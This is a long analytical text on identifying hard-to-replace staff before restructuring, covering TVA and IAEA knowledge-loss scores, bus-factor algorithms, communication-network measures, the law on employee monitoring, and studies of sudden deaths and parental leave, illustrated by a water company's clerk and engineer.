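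FMEA also takes time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 analyses, completed eight, and dropped seven because the participants were too busy. Language models can now draft the rows and software can look up the priorities, but people who know the work still have to check the scores. A company can save some of their time by having them score severity first and stop if nobody would notice the loss.

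### Scoring who might leave

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company in the southern United States, devised a simpler score for a different problem, the loss of staff to retirement. It had shrunk from 53,000 employees in 1980 to under 12,600 in 2006 and had recruited few young people, so about a third of its staff could retire within five years. From 1999 it asked employees when they expected to leave, and about 80% answered. It scored each position on how soon the holder would leave and how hard the holder would be to replace, then multiplied the two scores.

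The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spread the method to other countries through a guide for managers, *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006). Eskom's *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024), from South Africa's national power company, also has a matrix of position and attrition factors. The agency's 2017 update, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, gives these scales:

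| Score | Expected departure | Difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; 3–5 years of training; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third year | Critical knowledge with some duplication or documentation; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important knowledge that is documented or that others on site have; 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth year | Up-to-date procedures exist; less than a year |
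| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common skills; little training |

A total of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, including a dated plan to replace the person, train the successor and have the successor shadow the current holder. At 16 to 19, managers should plan how and when to recruit. At 10 to 15, they should look ahead, for instance by hiring graduates or improving the process. Below 10, they need only recognize what the position does and decide whether to refill it.

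The departure dates were not very reliable. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006) found that 64% of the employees who retired in the 2005 financial year left earlier than they had said or than TVA had assumed. Some staff were uneasy about how management would use their answers, and others knew little about their retirement benefits.

Scores for difficulty can be wrong too. The IAEA warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as having unique knowledge, and recommends that the management team review the scores together. Tennessee Valley Authority's *Knowledge Retention* describes "Ron", a systems engineer whose knowledge amazed his plant managers. But two or three other engineers knew almost as much about each of his systems.

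### When the employer decides who leaves

A low total can mean that a person is easy to replace, or only that the person is not about to retire. An optimizer that cuts people because their totals are low could therefore cut someone who is hard to replace. Suppose the water company's engineer scores 5 for difficulty and plans to stay for ten years. The total is 1 × 5 = 5, in the lowest band. If the company puts the engineer on the list of cuts, the departure is due this year, so the total becomes 5 × 5 = 25, the highest possible.

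TVA's figures show how large the difference can be. Boyles (2008), in a presentation with the same title as the 2006 guide, gave the 2007 scores of nearly 12,000 positions. Only 12 scored 20 or more, which he presented as a good result, and for planning retirements it was. But 48 positions had the top score for difficulty, and 30 of these had a total of 5 because their holders were not expected to leave for years. If TVA had been free to dismiss anyone, it would have had to give every position a 5 for departure, and 379 positions would have scored 20 or more instead of 12.

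Once everybody under consideration has a departure score of 5, only the difficulty score can rank them, and it would miss the clerk. Issuing an order number takes minutes to learn, so a manager would probably rate the difficulty of replacing the clerk as 1 or 2, giving a total of at most 10. Yet losing the clerk makes harm to customers more than ten times as likely. The scale is based on the assumption that important knowledge takes a long time to acquire, and it has no separate score for what happens when that knowledge is missing. For proposed cuts, a company would do better to score the harm separately, as FMEA does, and use training time to judge how early it must start preparing.

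### What can replace a person

A company that finds a critical role does not have to keep the same person in it forever. TVA considered a wide range of remedies, and insurers sell another. They differ in whether the work still gets done:

| Remedy | Does it restore the function? | Example at the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-training | Yes, once a colleague can do the job | Both operators learn to issue order numbers |
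| Documentation | Only if somebody has the skill and authority to follow it | The clerk writes down how to issue a number |
| Successor | Yes, after training | A second engineer learns the repair before the first leaves |
| Retained contract | Yes, if the contractor comes in time | The former engineer stays on call for a fee |
| Removing the task | It ends the need for it | The repair firm agrees to come without an order number |
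| Key-person insurance | No, it pays for the loss | A policy pays out if the engineer dies |

Documentation takes the least effort of these when the work already consists of paperwork. "Donna", another of TVA's examples, was the only expert on several important annual reports, but she had detailed files and checklists, and her successor needed little more than those and an explanation. Documentation would not have been enough for "Byron", a foreman who judged corrosion inside pipes by tapping them with a certain wrench and listening, so TVA had him coach several colleagues and kept a video of him at work. Boeing also had written instructions, but they did not prevent the door plug accident.

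Cross-training suits the clerk's role well. If the operators can get the contractor to come as reliably as the clerk does, the company can cut the clerk without putting customers in more danger. The operators should practise from time to time, since they will need the skill only about once in ten years. Removing the task might be better still. TVA's account suggests that if only one person can fix an ancient machine, it may be wiser to replace the machine. The water company could sign a standing agreement with the repair firm that lets an operator call it out directly, up to a spending limit.

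Losing the engineer is harder to remedy. A successor may need months or years of training, and a repair contract doesn't cover maintenance of the alarm. Keeping the former engineer on contract could cover both repairs and alarm maintenance, but the company would still rely on one person, who may be unavailable when the dosing fails. This arrangement works best as a temporary measure while someone else learns the job.

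Key-person insurance normally pays a company when a named employee dies or becomes too ill to work. The money can cover lost income or recruiting costs, so it may eventually help restore the function, but it cannot get dosing equipment repaired within 24 hours. The insurance also doesn't normally pay when the company dismisses the employee, so it is almost irrelevant to a planned cut.

A company has to finish whichever remedy it chooses before the person leaves, and somebody has to check that it did. TVA won awards for its programme, but in April 2006 it had 41 positions in the highest band, and its personnel department had received no information on plans to retain the knowledge for the 18 outside the nuclear division. TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Risk Mitigation Actions to Support Workforce Readiness and Availability* (2026) examined a broader programme against staff shortages.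 TVA had completed 13 of 14 planned actions, 11 of them before it prepared its risk estimates for 2025. Those estimates were the same as the year before, at a 70% probability and a cost of $300 million. The actions may have helped, but TVA had not measured their overall effect. The water company could check its remedy in an afternoon by sending the clerk home and asking an operator to get the contractor to come.

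## Finding dependence in work records and communication networks

Fault trees and FMEA tables require people who know the work and have time to describe it. Most organizations also have years of electronic records of that work, which software can search in minutes. Programmers have taken this furthest because their tools record who made each change to every file. Other researchers use messages or surveys to map who talks to whom. Both approaches are good at finding people who do a lot of work or know many colleagues, but much worse at finding someone the organization needs once in ten years.

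### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code history | Who changed each file | People who review, explain or run the software without changing it |
| Tickets | Who closed each problem | The colleague who supplied the answer |
| Access and transaction logs | Who has performed an action, and who never has | Whether anybody else could perform it |
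| On-call rotas | Who should answer an alarm | Whom that person phones next |
| Email and calendar metadata | Who is in contact with whom, and how often | What they discussed, and anything they said in person |
| Surveys | Whom people say they go to for help | Contacts they forget or would rather not mention |

An optimizer usually counts the activity in these records. Searching them for actions that only one person has ever performed is more useful. At the water company, the accounts still contain the emergency order from that Sunday three years ago, with the clerk's name on it. A search of the past year would miss that order. A longer search would find it, along with many false alarms, because one person often does a task out of habit when several colleagues could do it. But the results would give the company a list of tasks to ask about.

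The people with the most knowledge to record may be too busy to record it. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a study of a national space research centre, six of ten participants said that turnover on their teams led to the loss of knowledge about past failures. One said that senior engineers' knowledge "isn't captured anywhere because they're so short on time".

### How a bus factor algorithm works

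The *bus factor*, or truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised what is probably the best-known way to estimate it from code history. They first calculate each developer's "degree of authorship" for each file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

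FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

Suppose Ann created a file and has changed it ten times, and Bill has changed it five times. Ann scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.64 − 0.58 = 5.46, and Bill scores 3.293 + 0.82 − 0.77 = 3.34. Bill's score is 61% of Ann's, so Ann counts as the sole author. Bill would also count as an author if he had made nine changes instead of five.

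The algorithm then removes people one at a time:

1. Find the developer who is an author of the most files.
2. Remove that developer and count the files that still have an author.
3. If at least half do, go back to the first step. Otherwise stop.

The bus factor is the number of people the algorithm removes. In a project with ten files, for example, Ann is the only author of four, Bill of three and Carol of one, and Ann and Bill share the other two. Removing Ann, who has six files, leaves six of the ten with an author. Removing Bill as well leaves only Carol's file with an author, so the bus factor is two, and the algorithm returns Ann and Bill.

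The algorithm stops before it reaches Carol. If Carol's one file shuts down an overheating pump, the project depends on her too, but the algorithm gives every file the same weight. The choice of files can therefore change the result a lot. Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Apple computers, had a bus factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out.

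The algorithm was tested on 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The bus factor was 1 for 34% of them and 2 for another 31%. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest, at 57. *Invisible Labor* (2025), a study of why volunteers leave such projects, cites a 2019 sample in which 57% had a bus factor of 1 and 25% had a bus factor of 2.

The cut-off of half the files is also questionable. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 269 engineers, and most thought a project would be in trouble before even 20% of its files had lost their authors. With a 20% cut-off, the ten-file project would be in trouble as soon as Ann left.

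### Comparing the estimates with developers' own judgment

Avelino and colleagues asked the developers of the projects they studied whether the algorithm had correctly named the main authors, and got usable replies from 62. Developers of 49 projects agreed at least partly. Fewer agreed that losing those people would cause trouble: 24 agreed, 6 partly agreed, 27 disagreed and 5 gave unclear answers. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over, and a few projects had already survived such a loss. Unlike a popular open-source project, which can attract new volunteers, a company has to find and pay a replacement.

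Asking people whether they agree with an answer they have been shown is a fairly weak test. Jabrayilzade and colleagues instead asked engineers at JetBrains, a software company, to estimate the bus factors of 13 of their own projects and name the key people. The researchers' algorithm used code reviews and meetings as well as code changes. Its estimates differed from the engineers' by an average of 5.46 people, compared with 5.80 for the 2016 algorithm. Of the people it named as key, 64% were on the engineers' lists, but it found only 39% of those the engineers had listed. The test had only 14 respondents, and the company had little data on code reviews.

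Some of the missing people may contribute in ways that code history does not record. Jabrayilzade and colleagues cite a comparison of algorithms on 35 open-source projects. In about a third of the projects, some key engineers contributed mainly through work such as reviewing, testing, writing documentation or helping others.

Other methods have done no better. Lisan and Norris (2024), in *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis*, asked the principal developers of scientific software projects how many key developers they had, and compared the replies with the results of several algorithms:

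| Project | Key developers, according to the principal developer | Bus factor, according to the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| PETSc | 7 | 28 to 32 |
| Hypre | 17 | 5 to 29 |
| LAMMPS | 4 | 23 to 24 |
| NWChem | 4 | 7 to 13 |

Most of these figures come from a method that counts everyone whose share of the work is at least half of an equal share. PETSc has 207 contributors, so anyone who did at least about a quarter of one percent of the work qualifies. The result may be a reasonable count of regular contributors, but it is weak evidence of how many of them the project can lose. Hypre's principal developer counted 17 key people and thought the project could carry on after losing three.

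The same removal procedure can give very different answers if the formula for expertise changes. Avelino and colleagues put the bus factor of Rails, a toolkit for building websites, at 9. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, used a newer formula and got 455. Rails had changed in the decade between the studies, but probably not by that much. A manager who wanted to know whether Rails could lose ten people would get opposite answers from the two studies.

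An estimate that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, because an optimizer will treat cuts as acceptable, whereas a low estimate may lead a company to train a backup it doesn't need.

### Newer tools

Recent tools make the calculation easier and more detailed. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) describes a website that calculates a bus factor for every folder and file, so a manager can see that one component depends on Carol even if the project as a whole doesn't. The website also rates each file's importance, but it does this by adding up the expertise of everyone who has worked on the file, so a short emergency script that one person wrote years ago would get a low rating.

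*Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool with a simulation mode. The user unticks the names of people who might leave, and the tool recalculates the bus factor of each file and folder. Unticking several names at once tests a whole plan of cuts. The tool can analyse 12,000 changes in 25 seconds.

The tool assumes that knowledge of a change halves every five months, and it ignores changes more than a year and a half old. People do forget code, and one developer told Avelino and colleagues that even the original author has to approach old enough code "with essentially fresh eyes". But if nobody has touched an emergency program for three years, the tool marks the file as inactive, even though its author may still be the only person who has ever understood it.

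### One person with two names

All of these calculations go wrong if the software misidentifies people. A developer who uses both a work and a personal email address looks like two people who know the same files, so an optimizer would treat them as backups for each other.

*A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) measured this error in nearly 190 million software projects. It used a simpler bus factor, the number of people responsible for half of a project's changes. In the raw data, 90.15% of projects depended on one person. Merging duplicate identities raised this to 96.48%. Most of these are tiny projects that only ever had one developer, so the 18.7 million projects that seemed to have a bus factor of at least two are more informative. After the merge, 64% of them turned out to depend on one person.

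A new email address can also look like a departure. In 4.1% of the files, the last author seemed to have been replaced by a newcomer who was actually the same person. Automated accounts can be mistaken for developers. The busiest account in the data, with 114.7 million changes, was a program that updates software components. When the researchers ranked accounts by how often they linked other developers, half of the top 50 were bots or placeholders such as "Your Name". Merging duplicate accounts only reduced this share to 38%, because bots aren't duplicates of anyone's account and removing them takes a separate check.

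A company with one personnel number for each employee can match records to people more easily than researchers who must guess from names and email addresses. It still needs to check for shared logins, contractors with several accounts, and automatic messages sent in somebody's name.

### When AI writes the code

Writing code has never guaranteed understanding it, and AI weakens the link further. Cury and Avelino examined code files that linked to ChatGPT conversations and found an average copying rate of 39%. They then simulated the effect on 24 popular projects by not crediting developers for 39% of the lines they had added to some of their files. The estimated bus factor fell in 86 of 120 simulations, typically by two people, and rose in one.

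Cury and Avelino assumed, but did not test, that developers learn less from code they copy. The simulation shows how sensitive the estimate is to that assumption. It can't show how many people understand the code.

Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that no such correction can work. When an AI agent writes a module and a person approves it, the record looks the same whether that person studied every line or none. Someone else may understand the module thoroughly from reading it but not appear in the record. Wheeler concludes that AI has made all authorship measures invalid.

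This conclusion is probably too strong. People who approve code may still be more likely to understand it than people who have never seen it, and Wheeler has no new data to show otherwise. But his alternative, asking people to predict how the system will behave or to find where a given change belongs, is sensible whether or not AI wrote the code. A company could also check his prediction that a team with a high measured bus factor but a poor understanding of its system will have trouble fixing failures that the bus factor did not indicate.

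### Measuring a network of people

Most work leaves no equivalent of code history, so analysts can instead use *organizational network analysis*, which maps and measures who communicates with, advises or relies on whom. The data can come from surveys or from passive sources, such as the senders and recipients of messages.

In *Advice tie reallocation under organizational downsizing*, Aalbers and Smit (2025) surveyed employees at a European payments company, asking them to tick the colleagues they generally went to for help and advice. To reduce recall errors, they kept only relationships used at least weekly. That cutoff is reasonable for studying daily advice, but it would miss people whom colleagues need only in an emergency. A company looking for hidden dependencies would need to ask about emergencies too.

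Passive data covers people who would never complete a survey, but the analyst must decide how much weight to give each message. *Exit Ripple Effects* (Gamba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counted each direct message as 1 and divided the weight of a group message by the number of people in the group, so a message in a group of ten added 0.1 to the link between each pair. These weights don't reflect how important a message was to the work.

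Software can calculate several measures from the map. A person's *degree* is the number of people they have ties with. *Betweenness* measures how often a person lies on the shortest chains of contacts between other people. For each pair of people, everyone between them on the shortest chain gets one point, and if several chains are equally short, the point is divided equally among the chains. An *articulation point* is a person whose removal would split the network into parts with no contact between them.

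In the water company's network, the manager has ties to all five other employees. Operator 1 also has ties to operator 2 and the engineer, and operator 2 has a tie to the analyst.

| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Betweenness with the contractor included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Operator 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Operator 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Analyst | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
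| Clerk | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The manager gets four points for linking the clerk to the operators, the analyst and the engineer, and one for linking the analyst to the engineer. The last point comes from two half points, because operator 1 can reach the analyst through either the manager or operator 2, and operator 2 can reach the engineer through either the manager or operator 1.

The clerk looks like the least important person in the company until the analyst adds the repair contractor, whose only tie is to the clerk. Every path to the contractor then runs through the clerk, whose betweenness rises from 0 to 5. The clerk also becomes an articulation point, as the manager already was. Many analyses of company email include only internal addresses and would miss the clerk's role.

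The engineer's betweenness is 0 in both versions. Everyone the engineer talks to can reach everyone else some other way, so the others could still communicate if the engineer left. Betweenness measures whether messages can get through, so it does not capture the organization's dependence on the engineer to repair dosing equipment.

### Looking for a group of key players

Since a restructuring removes several people at once, the company should also look at groups. The network researcher Stephen Borgatti called the task of finding the most important group the *key player problem*. One version is to find the group whose removal would most break up the network. The other, which is useful for spreading information, is to find the group that can reach the most other people. Borgatti pointed out that the people with the highest individual scores may not form the best group.

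One way to measure the damage from removing people is to count the pairs of remaining people who can no longer reach each other, even through others. At the water company, for example, the manager and the clerk have the highest betweenness. Removing them leaves five people, counting the contractor, and cuts off 4 of the 10 pairs. Removing the manager and either operator instead cuts off 8 of the 10.

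That describes the network accurately, but it would be a poor guide to staff cuts. Removing the clerk and either the engineer or the analyst cuts off 4 of the 10 pairs. In the fault tree, however, a dosing fault has a 28% chance of causing harm if the clerk and the analyst are gone, and is certain to cause harm if the clerk and the engineer are gone.

### What happened to networks after people left

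Gamba and colleagues studied departures at a large holding company with about 120,000 employees on its instant messaging system. In 2021, new government rules banned part of the company's business, and many people left. The researchers had no list of departures, so they inferred about 40,000 from accounts that stopped sending messages and checked these against messages up to mid-2022.

For each employee who left, they identified everyone who had been in contact with that person ten to six weeks before the departure. They excluded the final weeks to avoid counting conversations about handing over work. They then compared the leavers' contacts with those of similar employees who had stayed.

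A measure of how closely the remaining colleagues were connected fell by 0.42 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups, and a measure of how many of their contacts knew each other fell by 0.33 more. The changes in the groups were roughly three to four times as large after the ban took effect as before. However, individuals tended to gain contacts in that period, perhaps because they had to look elsewhere for help.

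The departure may not have caused all of this. More of the departed person's contacts also left or went silent, as would happen if the company closed a whole team. The researchers adjusted for the smaller number of people but could not tell a resignation from a layoff.

One of their results suggests that betweenness can overstate the damage a departure would do to the network, because the score assumes that everybody else's contacts will stay the same. Some of the people who left had linked colleagues who otherwise had little to do with each other, a position that betweenness often rates highly. After they left, their contacts communicated less, but ended up in fewer separate clusters than the contacts of other people who left. The remaining colleagues seem to have made some of the missing connections themselves.

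Aalbers and Smit followed two departments through a sudden round of layoffs. The advice network shrank from 50 people to 33, as 24 left it and 7 joined. Of the 106 original advice relationships, 20 survived, and people formed 60 new ones.

The departures alone can explain most of the 86 lost relationships, since they would have ended about 78 if the people who left had an average number of relationships. But 60 new relationships also formed, and patterns of advice-seeking changed. Before the layoffs, each step up in rank multiplied the odds that colleagues would ask a person for advice by about 1.6. Afterwards that effect disappeared, and employees were more likely to consult people of their own rank. A map of the old network would therefore have been a poor guide to who would help whom after the layoffs.

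Neither study measured whether any work suffered. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that they had no productivity data, and Aalbers and Smit measured only who asked whom for advice. Older research has the same gap. Aalbers and Smit cite Shah's 2000 work on how layoffs cut informal ties, and Gamba and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Krackhardt and Porter in which departures could make the remaining employees more satisfied and committed. These studies are evidence that departures change relationships and attitudes, but they do not establish that losing a central person harms an important function more than losing a peripheral one.

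### Gaming the measures and disappearing from them

If employees learn that an optimizer uses these measures, they can raise their scores without becoming more useful. A programmer can split one change into ten, and anyone can ask to be copied on more messages. Suppose the water company's engineer starts exchanging emails with the repair contractor. The engineer's betweenness rises from 0 to 2.7 and the clerk's falls from 5 to 1.3, even though the clerk is still the only person who can issue an order number.

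The engineer might have sent those emails for good reasons, so the company could not detect this kind of gaming just by looking for odd behaviour. It would do better not to use the scores to decide who keeps a job. People would then have less reason to manipulate them, and an unusual score could prompt a conversation about who does what.

People on leave face the opposite problem, as in the allegations against Meta, because they create no new records. The method Gamba and colleagues used would count people as having left if they had not returned to work before the data ended. A bus factor tool that halves the credit for past work every five months would cut a developer's credit by more than half during a six-month leave. The company should calculate scores for people on leave from the months before they left, and compare them with colleagues' scores for the same months.

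Even accurate scores can cause problems. Some engineers who spoke to Jabrayilzade and colleagues worried that a list of key developers would make the people on it feel irreplaceable and everyone else feel undervalued. The researchers did not intend their tool for personnel decisions and recommend that each team decide whether to use it.

### The law on monitoring staff

An employer may be able to analyse everybody's messages but not be legally allowed to. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to metadata about identifiable employees as well as to the text of their messages. An employer needs a legal basis for the analysis, must tell employees what it collects and why, and cannot freely reuse data it gathered for another purpose. For example, an employer may find it hard to justify using security logs to choose whom to dismiss. Asking for consent seldom solves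 the problem, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had monitored a man's messages and dismissed him for using a work account for personal conversations. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life, partly because they had not established whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring in advance. The court distinguished monitoring the flow of messages from reading their content, which is more intrusive. A network analysis that uses only senders, recipients and times is therefore easier to defend, but it still needs a legitimate purpose and proper notice. In Germany, an employer must also reach agreement with the works council, where there is one, before introducing a technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

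American employers have more freedom. Federal law restricts intercepting messages but has exceptions for consent and some ordinary business uses. Some states add their own rules. New York, for example, requires private employers that monitor email or internet use to give new employees written notice.

Telling employees about the analysis makes it easier for them to game it, but keeping it secret is often illegal and would make them less willing to answer questions about their work. The employer can avoid much of this difficulty by collecting less data. The water company, for example, can learn from its purchasing records that only the clerk has ever issued an emergency order number, without collecting anyone's email.

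## What happened when people left suddenly

A high score for a role predicts that work would suffer if its holder left. Past departures can be used to test this prediction, but most are poor evidence. Akerman and Holzheu (2026), in *Lost Knowledge and New Products*, point out that workers may leave a firm because it is declining, and that a firm may let them go because it has little prospect of expanding. If sales then fall, the firm's existing trouble may have caused both the departure and the fall in sales.

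Layoffs can mislead in the other direction because managers try to cut people they can spare. A history of harmless layoffs mostly shows that managers sometimes choose well. An optimizer trained on that history would learn that cuts do little damage, then apply that lesson to the people managers had decided to keep.

Economists have studied departures that the employer did not choose and that had little to do with its performance, such as sudden deaths, hospital stays, and long parental leave under a new law. These departures differ from job cuts. A sudden death leaves no time for a handover, but the firm usually tries to fill the post, whereas a company cutting a post does not.

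### Deaths in small firms

*How Substitutable Are Workers* (2024) examined 33,983 deaths in German firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus chose full-time workers under 65 who had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, so that few firms could have expected the death. They matched each worker who died with a living worker of the same age, sex and education, on similar pay in a firm of the same size, then compared how the two firms changed.

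The average firm soon returned to its usual size. It employed 0.34 fewer people than the comparison firm in the first year after the death and 0.12 fewer in the second. After that the gap was too small to detect.

Jäger and colleagues had no suitable data on revenue or productivity, so they looked for signs of damage in wages. A firm that could immediately hire somebody equally good would have no reason to pay its remaining staff more. But after a worker died, the remaining full-time staff earned an average of €187 (about 0.7%) more in the first year and were slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, the extra pay for all colleagues totaled €4,241, or 13% of the dead worker's annual salary.

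Jäger and colleagues estimated from these patterns that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. The lower figure allows for the possibility that colleagues earned more partly because they worked longer hours. Surveys of what employers spend on hiring and training typically find a cost of about one month's pay. If the new estimates are right, a company that cuts a post and later has to refill it must first save between eight months' and almost three years' salary to break even.

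The gains went mainly to colleagues in the same broad occupation, who could presumably do some of the missing work. When a manager died, colleagues in other occupations tended to earn less, although these estimates are imprecise. Managers here include people who schedule work or check its quality, and without them those colleagues were probably worth less to the firm. An optimizer that checks only whether somebody else can take over a task would miss this kind of loss.

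A worker is probably harder to replace in a thin local labour market, where few people do the same job. The evidence for this from Germany is weak. Colleagues in the same occupation gained €187 in thin markets and €122 in thick ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) cites stronger evidence from Italy, where Sauvagnat and Schivardi found that executives' deaths harmed firms only if the local labour market was thin. A company can allow for this by estimating how many people within commuting distance could do a job.

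Akerman and Holzheu studied the products that firms do not launch, a loss that a firm's own records would never show. They used Swedish data to identify which products each worker had helped to make at previous employers. When a worker died suddenly, they compared the products that worker had known with other products the same firm might have introduced. Grief and general disruption should affect both groups of products, so a difference between them points to lost knowledge.

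After a worker died, the firm's yearly chance of launching a product the worker had known fell by about 0.7 percentage points, or 27% of its usual level. The effect was largest in the first year and then faded. It was about twice as large for workers with a university education and much smaller for products close to the firm's core business, probably because more people knew about those products. For a product worth $10 million, the expected loss is $70,000 per worker, which gives a firm a rough idea of how much it could reasonably spend on training a second person.

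### People who worked closely together

Replacing an employee does not necessarily restore what colleagues could do with that employee. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, followed the co-inventors of 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors earned 4% less than a comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

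Inventors at the same employer who had never patented with the person who died had no comparable loss. The loss was greater for those who had collaborated extensively with that person, and most of it came from joint inventions that were never made. Jaravel and colleagues also found that partnerships became more valuable with experience, which suggests that a replacement with identical qualifications would need years to become as useful.

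The result is similar for prominent scientists. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The decline began only several years after the death, according to *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), a summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Superstar Extinction* found that the decline depended more on whether collaborators worked on similar ideas to the scientist than on whether they were physically or socially close.

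A company looking for dependencies is therefore likely to learn more from records of joint work than from an organization chart or a count of messages. Two engineers who have designed ten machines together may depend on each other more than two who share an office and email every day.

### Small averages and large extremes

In *Do CEOs Matter*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used hospital records to study chief executives' absences at 12,753 Danish firms. A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced a firm's operating profitability by 5.8%, or half a percentage point. The effect was larger when the chief executive was young or highly educated, in growing firms, and in family firms, where power is concentrated. It was about half as large when other senior managers were in hospital.

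Failing firms might make their bosses ill, so the researchers repeated the analysis with illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. They also analyzed the deadliest diseases separately, because people are unlikely to delay treatment for those until business is quiet. The results were similar both times.

Jenter and colleagues identified 152 sudden deaths among the chief executives of listed American companies. Share prices fell by an average of only 1% in the four days around the announcement, too little to distinguish from chance, but they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Average operating performance also hardly changed, because large gains at some companies offset large losses at others.

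The two studies measure different things. A company whose chief executive is in hospital has to manage without one, while a company whose chief executive has died appoints a successor, who may be better than the last one. Abolishing a post without replacing its holder is more like the hospital case.

Jenter and colleagues also found that prices fell by an average of 6.7% at the smallest third of companies but rose by 1.6% at the largest third. Prices fell when the dead executive was under 59 and rose when the executive was over 65. Together, all the features of executives and companies that they tested explained only a small part of the variation in price changes.

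Shareholders' reactions to an executive's death helped predict whether the company would survive. Companies whose shares fell most after the death were 8.5 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than similar companies, while those whose shares rose most were 5.7 points less likely to fail. Investors evidently knew things about particular executives that age, tenure and company size did not reveal. This is a good reason to ask people who know the work before relying on a formula. However, investors could react only to what they knew, and they would not have known about an employee like the water company's clerk.

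### Nurses on leave in Denmark

In 1994 Denmark began offering parents up to a year of leave for each child under nine. Many nurses took it, and employers could not find enough substitutes because nurses need a licence and employers could not freely raise wages. Friedrich and Hackmann (2017), in *The Returns to Nursing*, compared parts of the health service that lost more nurses with parts that lost fewer. They estimated that the number of working nurses fell by 12%, or 1,200 nurses, and that deaths among nursing home residents aged 85 and over rose by 13%, or 1,700 deaths a year.

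The published version, Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), estimates that hospitals lost 15% of their nurses and nursing homes lost 10%. Medical Xpress' *Generous parental leave leads to staff shortages, nursing home deaths* (2021) reports an estimate that each 1% reduction in nurses raised the death rate among these residents by 1.9%.

Hospitals lost a larger share of their nurses than nursing homes did, but the researchers found no increase in deaths there, only more patients returning within 30 days. Hospital doctors diagnose and treat the most serious cases. In nursing homes, where nurses outnumbered doctors by about 300 to 1, nurses were largely responsible for noticing when a resident needed to go to hospital. In Kellogg Insight's *Nursing Shortages Cause Real Harm to Patients. Policymakers Should Pay Attention* (2021), Friedrich explains that nurses under time pressure monitor patients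 less carefully and can miss acute conditions. After the reform, the sickest residents went to hospital less often, and more residents died of heart and lung conditions that a hospital could have treated.

Nurses were thus far more critical in nursing homes than in hospitals, because only hospitals had another group who could catch what the nurses missed. A method that scores job titles or counts care staff as a single group would not detect this difference. Nursing homes fully replaced the nursing assistants who went on leave, but the assistants could not do the nurses' work.

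A nursing home manager could easily have missed the harm. Denmark had 1,075 nursing homes with an average of 36 beds, so 1,700 extra deaths a year amount to about 1.6 per home. A manager could put that down to chance in a home full of very old people, so finding the pattern required national records.

### When every core developer leaves

In the title of *Myth* (2024), Nourry, Kondo and colleagues reject the idea that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source software, but their results do not support this rejection well. They ran the 2016 bus factor algorithm on 36,464 projects, once for each year of a project's history, and looked for projects that had lost every core developer. They counted a developer as gone after at least a year without changes.

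About 90% of the projects had lost their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new one. In 96% of the recoveries, just one person took over, which left the project dependent on a single developer, as most had been before. The projects that recovered tended to be older and have more contributors.

The title is easier to defend if it means that open-source software as a whole survives these losses. A finished program may also keep working for years without changes, and Nourry and colleagues did not measure whether users suffered. As with ordinary turnover, many volunteers may have left because nobody needed the program anymore, so the study does not establish how much damage the departures caused.

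Applying even the 27% to companies would be risky. Users who depend on open-source code can read it and start repairing it without being hired, but an outsider can't take over the water company's dosing equipment. A company can hire a replacement, but the German firms took about two years to close the gap in staff, and a dosing fault has to be repaired within 24 hours.

### Losses that need a rare trigger

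All these studies measure outcomes that occur often enough to compare, such as wages, patents, profits and deaths in nursing homes. They would probably miss a role that matters once in ten years.

Suppose 100 companies like the water company each lost their clerk and needed a year to find someone else who could issue an emergency order number. About ten would harm customers during that year, compared with one if the clerks had stayed. The other 90 would see no sign that anything was wrong. A researcher comparing average profits or wages might well conclude that clerks are easy to replace.

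The danger can also remain long after personnel records show that staffing is back to normal. The new clerk can process invoices from the first week, but may not know that emergency order numbers exist.

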